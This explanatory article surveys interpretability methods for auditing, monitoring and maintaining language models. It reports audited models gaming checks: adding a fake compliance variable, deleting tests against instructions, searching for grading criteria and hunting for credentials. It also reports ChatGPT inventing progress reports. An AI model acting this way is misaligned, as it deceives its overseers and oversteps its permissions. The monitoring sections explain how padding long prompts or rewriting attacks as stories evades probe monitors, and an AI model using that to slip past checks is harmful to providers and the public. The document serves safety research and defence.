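OpenAI also tests models by removing identifying details from real conversations and having the models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. This method avoids many of the artificial features of a written test, but models can still recognize that they are being tested from inconsistencies in the simulated responses.

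### Explaining behaviour found in tests

White-box methods can also help explain problems found by ordinary tests. Before the release of Opus 4.6, automated audits showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one example, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could look like deliberate deception.

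The NLA descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read across the transcript suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its final answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, a method that estimates which SAE features caused a particular output. In the graph, the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

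The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in 2026, reports wider use of these methods. During training, researchers regularly sampled transcripts and measured SAE features related to deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. Researchers reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one transcript, the model searched the file system for grading criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

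In one case, the task prohibited macros, but the model used them anyway and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, to its script. It wrote nothing about grading, but NLA descriptions referred to the variable as a compliance marker for "potential checkers". In another case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify tests. About 10% of the NLA descriptions mentioned a grader, although the model's written reasoning never did.

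In the case of the deleted test file, the SAE showed no features for reasoning about a grader. Anthropic still trusts the NLA here because the idea appeared at so many tokens, and suspects that the SAE's dictionary lacked the concept. Anthropic did not test whether the unstated reasoning caused the behaviour.

The researchers ran causal tests on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting another programmer's work. They took real transcripts from internal use, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. During these continuations, they steered the model with directions derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions.

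Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Without steering, stronger activation of positive emotions also tended to come before destructive actions, so an auditor who looked only for signs of anger or distress could have missed the warning. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotion directions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to stop and consider the risks.

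In one transcript from a related steering experiment, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. Subtracting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In some other scenarios, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour before stronger steering led to refusal. Testing only one strength could therefore make a feature appear to prevent misbehaviour when weaker steering would increase it.

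Most of these experiments used earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the destructive behaviour is much less severe and frequent in the final version.

Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in audits of Mythos Preview, after removing transcripts that openly mentioned a test. It applied the NLA at the start of each model turn. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In Claude Code transcripts, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the NLA, although both flagged some of the same transcripts.

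When the researchers suppressed awareness in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through cooperation with misuse. It remained below the levels in unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The newest system cards

Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while its internal activity indicates that it is aware they are wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

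Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. White-box results are consistent with this finding. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored its findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted individual turns, whether or not the suspicion affected a choice.

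The figures come from the system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. The post argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge may decide that awareness influenced a choice without knowing what the model would otherwise have done. Suppression experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are an attempt to find this out.

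OpenAI's account of the system cards for its GPT-6.2 models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, lists only behavioural tests. These check whether the models bypass restrictions, mislead users, take improper actions, coordinate with other agents without authorisation, or break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The account also describes monitoring during training and the use of AI agents to search for misbehaviour, but it describes no method that reads activations.

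### Effects on release decisions

There is no clear public example of a developer withholding or delaying a model because of what it found in the model's activations. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but it did so because the model could find and exploit software flaws (thezvi, *Claude Mythos*). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Even the decision not to publish Haiku 4.5's full results was based on the model's explicit statements, not its activations.

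For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and presented its argument as a list of changes from earlier assessments. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted that the model's greater capabilities weakened some of its supporting claims, but considered the conclusion secure without them. thezvi agrees with the rating but worries that this format could lead Anthropic to rely on an argument for too long, explaining away one more small change with each release.

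White-box evidence has had clearer effects on the work before a release decision than on the decision itself. Anthropic corrected some of the training problems it found in Mythos Preview using SAE features, and the researchers on Sonnet 4.5 recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several supporting claims weak, and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

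## Use in deployment

Evaluation before release covers a limited set of prompts. Once a model is public, anyone can send it a request, and some people will ask for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers train models to refuse, but Kramár and colleagues judge that current training is not robust enough to prevent misuse. Providers therefore add monitors that check requests or replies as they come through. The monitor can be a second language model, though one about as capable as the model it guards can double the cost of every request.

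### What a probe costs

Probes avoid most of this cost because they reuse activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. All that remains is a multiplication and an addition for each number in the activation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the cost for a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

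A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. A provider pays for monitoring on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless, so this difference largely determines which checks it can afford to run on all of them. Checks that need little computation also suit failure detection on robots, which have little time to run a second model between movements.

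### Short attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest design is the mean-pooled linear probe. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, and a learned direction w:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above 0, each token of a harmful passage scores 4, and every other token scores −1. A 100-token prompt with a 50-token harmful passage scores (50 × 4 − 50 × 1) ÷ 100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a 100,000-token prompt, the score is (50 × 4 − 99,950 × 1) ÷ 100,000, or about −1, and the probe doesn't flag it. An attacker could hide a harmful request by pasting a large amount of ordinary code around it.

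The MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first transforms each activation xⱼ into yⱼ. The probe has several learned directions, v₁ to v_H, and adds up the highest score that any token reaches along each one:

score = maxⱼ (v₁ · yⱼ) + maxⱼ (v₂ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ (v_H · yⱼ)

With a single direction and the token scores above, the prompt scores 4 at either length, so the surrounding code no longer hides the attack. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000.

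For most of their further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages the scores in each window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, a stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.5, which is below the threshold, while a window inside the harmful passage still averages 4. The real probe also learns to weight some tokens in each window more than others.

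These are the error rates on some of the test sets. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in short prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.76% | 0.4% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
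| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 11.37% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.58% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 16.01% | 2.21% |

The overall error covers nine test sets. A false alarm on an unrelated prompt counts ten times as much in it as a missed attack, because a provider can't use a monitor that often blocks ordinary users.

All three probes in the table learned only from short prompts and conversations. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. A probe trained on long prompts had an overall error of 2.38%, so the sliding window gets most of the benefit without the extra cost. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them, search through about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar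 to MultiMax, and its best probe had an error of 2.53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the sliding-window probe's error.

### Probes and language models together

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their full results Flash and Pro both have lower overall error than every probe. The probes come close to Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and they beat Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three models.

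The two kinds of classifier also make different mistakes. The sliding-window probe flagged 6.71% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, while Flash flagged 14.09%. The probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. Flash was better at catching attacks that develop over several turns, missing 13.51% compared with the probe's 26.25%.

A cascade takes advantage of this by using the language model only for doubtful cases. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to the language model. When Flash classified about 8% of cases, the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost.

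Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different threshold settings. The uncertainty is wide at most settings, and the evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the exact ranking.

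Neither the probes nor the cascade solves the problem of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and adjusts to it. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The sliding-window probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, Pro 33.87% and Flash 20.65%. Each rewrite was a single attempt, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

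All these error rates come from test sets, so they do not show how many attacks the probes in public versions of Gemini stop.

### Anthropic's probe-first classifiers

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the activations of every layer and scores the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. A reply that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous in the context of the question. The Gemini probes in the study above check only what the user sends.

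A probe that scores a reply while the model is still writing it is harder to train, because each training label covers a complete exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, and the model gives dangerous instructions in only one of them. Ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm on the shared opening, because only one of the two is labelled harmful.

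Cunningham and colleagues fix this by weighting each position in the exchange by the exponential of the probe's score there. If three positions score −2, −1 and 3, their weights are e⁻² ≈ 0.14, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e³ ≈ 20.1, so the third position accounts for about 98% of the total. The probe can then score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm at any point. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token matters less. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which means storing only one number.

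In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a fine-tuned model about a third of that size. The probe worked best when it used all the layers, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding, and did worse with fewer layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers.

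Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave a larger improvement than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The fine-tuned classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than with the probe's, which suggests that the probe picks up signals the classifiers miss.

The final system uses this combination as its second stage. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted score:

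final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the conversation would continue. In Google's cascade, a high enough probe score can flag a prompt by itself, whereas here the probe can't trigger a refusal until the classifier has also processed the exchange.

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which means that it scored the exchanges without affecting the replies. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had passed on. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with three systems that have no probe:

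| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Most of the drop in computation from 27.8 to 3.5 comes from replacing the small classifier, which had to read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the third system's computation. The rest comes from sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10%. The 3.5 is a percentage of the computation used by the old safeguard, the first system in the table, not of the computation used to run Claude. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier version of its classifiers added about 23% to the computation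 needed to run the model. If the first system adds about as much, the new one adds less than 1%.

The new system is less clearly better in the other two columns. It refuses slightly more traffic than the second and third systems. Its low jailbreak rate is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which took hired testers an estimated 1,736 hours. At the third system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced one or two, so the two systems may be equally hard to break. No tester found a method that made the model answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

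### False alarms when harm is rare

Both systems need a second stage because almost all traffic is harmless. On short prompts, Google's sliding-window probe catches 91.42% of attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Suppose that a million short prompts arrive and one in 10,000 is an attack, so there are 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary prompts. Then:

- attacks flagged: 100 × 0.9142 ≈ 91
- ordinary prompts flagged: 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

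About 7,091 prompts are flagged, of which 91, or 1.3%, are attacks. A provider that blocked all of them would block about 77 harmless prompts for each attack. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, about 57% of the prompts flagged by the same probe would be attacks.

Suppose the provider then sends the 7,091 flagged prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and catches 91.42% of short attacks. If the two classifiers made their mistakes independently, Flash would flag about 21 of the 7,000 ordinary prompts and 84 of the 91 attacks. About 80% of the remaining flags would then be correct, and Flash would have processed less than 1% of the traffic, but it would miss seven attacks that the first classifier caught. In practice the same strange prompts often mislead both classifiers,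 so the real result would be worse. This is why it matters that Anthropic's probe and its text classifier disagree as often as they do.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. A user who asks for recipes will almost never be flagged, but a security engineer's ordinary questions resemble attacks. In Google's test, the sliding-window probe flags about one in 15 legitimate security questions.

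The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's refusal rate. Refusing 0.05% of a million exchanges means 500 refusals, including justified ones. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system refused all of them, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful.

### Probes in OpenAI's monitoring

Google and Anthropic use probes to look for users who misuse a model, while OpenAI uses them to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or unauthorised actions by an agent. OpenAI described its system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. Activation probes are the first of the system's four layers, called "Layer 0". The layers above are a language model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, an agent that investigates flagged cases, and an automated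 investigation that can alert staff.

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many suspicious cases as possible and accepts more false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This makes sense for a first screen, because a false alarm leads to only one more review by a language model, while a case the probes miss gets no further review.

To limit that risk, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag. It does so because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, as the Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports in *OpenAI* (2026). Probes learn from labelled examples, and developers have none for kinds of misbehaviour they haven't yet seen.

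The random sample also lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real problems in the 5% sample, all the unflagged activity probably contains about 60. The sample is much better at revealing a recurring problem than a single event. An incident that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, but if they miss 20 incidents of the same kind, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

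OpenAI does not use the probes for some of its most sensitive work. NDTV Profit reports that reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, and its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, go straight to the language-model reviewer. The article attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they would flag too much of this activity to save any work. OpenAI has the reviewer check all activity in these cases and uses probes where it considers some filtering acceptable.

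Probes therefore only select activity for closer review, which later layers carry out mostly from text and records of actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Other companies are developing probes for similar purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time from a clear internal signal that accompanies it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Any such probe reads the activations of one particular model, so its developer has to recheck it after each update and often refit it.

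### Steering in live products

The Google, Anthropic and OpenAI systems use internal signals to decide whether to block a request or an agent, pass it to another check, alert staff or pause the work. As described, they do not steer the model by changing its activations. The best-known public use of steering dates from May 2024, when Anthropic let people talk for a day to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a strongly amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. It was a research demonstration with no safety purpose. If a provider steered a live product without announcing it, outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they would see only the text.

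Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations takes about as little computation as running a probe, but the evidence suggests that it usually controls behaviour less well than a prompt and has side effects on other behaviours and abilities. A steered model is in effect a slightly different model, so a provider would need to repeat its safety tests for each vector and strength it planned to use.

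A provider could limit these problems by steering only when a probe flags a request. But at the rates in the earlier example, about 7,000 of the 7,091 steered conversations would be harmless, and those users would get subtly altered answers with no sign of the change. A refusal is at least visible, so the user can rephrase the request or complain, and the provider can count its mistakes. Anthropic has an older model answer the requests that Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block, which is milder than refusing and needs no steering.

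Steering would be more attractive if it could prevent harm where blocking is too blunt, such as in a long agent task that has drifted off course. Developers are exploring options between blocking and steering. The probe-triggered corrections in Prasad and colleagues' system change the text that the model continues from, but not its activations. Cunningham and colleagues propose feeding classifier signals directly into how a model chooses its next words, but they list this as future work.

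## Use in maintenance after release

Developers usually change a model after release, by fine-tuning it, replacing it with a new version, or rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run (quantisation). Each of these changes can shift the activations that probes, steering vectors and SAEs depend on, so the developer has to maintain these tools along with the model.

### Whether old tools still work

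Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers. Harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so a probe can read the first number and flag anything above 2.5. Fine-tuning then moves the harmful average to (1, 4), while the harmless one stays at (1, 1). The activations still separate the two groups, but the old probe scores both at 1 and flags nothing.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often updates make activation monitors less accurate. Duan trained linear probes for four properties on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases after quantisation, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model. AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as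 unusable, in about one in seven fine-tuned cases and no quantised cases.

The damage also depended on the property the probe detects. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them in 8%. Some of the fine-tunes retrained how the model handles personal information, which may explain part of the difference. A provider that can tolerate few false alarms would notice even moderate drops. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points after an update.

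The information was usually still in the activations, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the map before the old probe. In the toy example, the map would swap the two numbers. This repaired all 111 degraded cases by Duan's lenient standard, which required a probe only to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. The probes for personal information and harmful requests regained nearly all of their lost performance. The method requires the old model or its saved activations, and Duan tested it only on light fine-tunes of two small models.

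A new model with a different design may have activations of a different length, which an old probe can't take as input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this by giving the probe the angles between each activation and the activations of 300 to 600 fixed example prompts, instead of the raw numbers. The number of angles is the same for every model, and the only setup is to run the examples through the new model once. On two tests of detecting unsafe replies, probes moved between six small models scored 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes of the same kind trained on the model itself.

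Probes sometimes failed completely when transferred to a new model. When Bakker and Louizos moved a probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, it scored 0.524, close to guessing. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the model contained the relevant information. A developer with no labelled examples from the new model could not tell whether the transfer had failed.

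Steering vectors seem to transfer less well than probes. Sadeghi and Becker moved both between models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and the steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar loss within model families. Vectors trained to improve maths performance in fine-tuned models gave the related base models 28–74% of the gain from the base models' own vectors.

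Replacing an SAE takes more resources than replacing any of the other tools. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that developers must train one for each model and layer. They may not need new SAEs after a light update, however. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a model that generates text by a different process from the transformers described earlier. Both sets of SAEs worked almost identically on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

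Refitting a probe requires labelled examples, a short training run and a new threshold. Refitting a steering vector means repeating the search over layers and strengths, and retesting for side effects. A new SAE needs no labelled data, but researchers have to interpret its features again.

### Finding what an update changed

Retesting old tools shows whether they still work, but not what the update did to the model. Model diffing addresses that by comparing the internals of the two versions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to study how emergent misalignment spreads from narrow bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in a single field. A version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers looked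 for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and recorded each feature's average activation in both.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with these features to find which ones affect behaviour. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted, at strengths that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. They selected the ten strongest.
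4. They read the texts on which those ten features are most active, to work out what each represents.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour.

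The feature's increase separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test, because the feature rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Reversing the change took little training. The researchers fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% (a single ambiguous answer) with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. On a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour did not quite return to their original level. Model diffing provided the explanation and the early warning, but the repair was ordinary fine-tuning and did not use the feature.

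Wang and colleagues call their case relatively easy because they already knew the bad behaviour, had questions that revealed it, and compared models that differed by one short fine-tune. They also ranked features using the fine-tuning data alone, without those questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the researchers did not test a way to pick out the harmful features without knowing what harm to look for.

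*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up, found persona features that control misalignment in four open models. It also points out that an SAE trained on the original model can show which existing features an update strengthened or weakened, but not features that the update created.

A crosscoder can find new features, because researchers train its dictionary on both models at once. Each dictionary item has one direction for each model, and the relative lengths of the two show whose concept it is:

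share for model A = ‖direction in A‖ ÷ (‖direction in A‖ + ‖direction in B‖)

A feature with lengths of 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B has a share of 0.9, so it belongs mostly to A. A share of 0.5 means that both models use it equally. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. The paper compares a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters, and reports a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature changed the replies accordingly. In simulations with known concepts, the design recovered more of the concepts unique to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

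Some differences that a crosscoder finds may not be real. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which a gap between shared and exclusive items appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 items for 700 concepts and disappeared when it had 4,096 items for 450 concepts. An auditor therefore needs to confirm an apparent difference by steering or by testing behaviour.

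Simpler comparisons can also reveal what a model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between two versions' activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Steering the fine-tuned model with this average makes it write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of a fine-tune more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But the signal mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary text, as it would in a realistic update.

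*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token, without using activations, and counts which tokens the update raises most often. When the fine-tuning data was diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text, this worked significantly better than the activation differences. On models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

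Replies alone can reveal differences between model versions. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes, including an increase in replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. Using a language model to describe the differences worked about as well as running the replies through a separate model with an SAE. Both methods failed to detect that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was female. The assumption did not show up in the replies, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

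### Repairing a fault

Light retraining to fix a known fault can hide it instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat replies. On standard questions the model seemed almost fully repaired. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembles the original training data, misaligned answers were ten times as common. The rate was still only 0.41%, compared with 0% before any fine-tuning. The problem was much larger when good data was mixed in with the bad. A model trained on a mix containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt, and almost never without it.

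These results suggest caution about the quick reversal in the OpenAI study, because Wang and colleagues measured it without such cues. A developer could check a repaired model by measuring the toxic persona feature on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the faulty data.

A developer can also use internal features to identify and remove faulty data, then train the model again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment on a small Gemma model in which researchers removed the half of a mixed code dataset closest to toxic features. Misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing examples at random and about as well as having a language model choose them.

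A developer can correct a wrong or outdated fact by editing the model's weights directly. Some methods locate the layers that store the fact and calculate a change to their weights, and others train a small network to produce the change. The goal is to correct one answer without affecting the rest of the model. Earlier studies found side effects on unrelated knowledge, and problems when developers made many edits in sequence.

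Edits can also wear off. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in several open models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks. These are some of the results with 1,000 edits:

| Model and editing method | Later fine-tuning | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | LoRA | 93.2% | 50.5% |
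| Llama 3.1, MEND | DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 82.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | LoRA | 99.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | All weights | 99.1% | 98.7% |

Limiting side effects may make an edit less durable. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, so that other answers stay the same. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite those directions because existing knowledge hardly uses them. Losing edits through later training is useful when somebody has planted a malicious one. Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed edits effectively, with a modest loss in performance on other tasks. The newest model tested dates from 2024, so the exact rates of loss may not apply to current models.

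A correction in the prompt, or in an external store that the model consults, leaves the weights unchanged, so later fine-tuning can't overwrite it as it can a weight edit. But the correction takes up space in each request, and a user's message can override it. A filter that reads only text is easy to keep when the model changes, whereas a filter based on a probe needs the checks that Duan recommends. Filters block a faulty answer without correcting it, so they suit dangerous requests better than wrong facts. A developer who expects frequent model updates therefore has good reason to keep small corrections outside the weights and to retest any weight edits after each fine-tune.

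### Learning from reported failures

All these repairs require the developer to know about the fault. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for unknown faults in ChatGPT using only the text of past conversations, from users whose settings allow it. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then judges whether something ChatGPT did may have caused this. Other steps group the cases and summarise the common problems. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

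In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, wrote one that deleted entire rows. In another, it repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The method also recovered known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, and o3 was better than o1, so the method should improve as models do.

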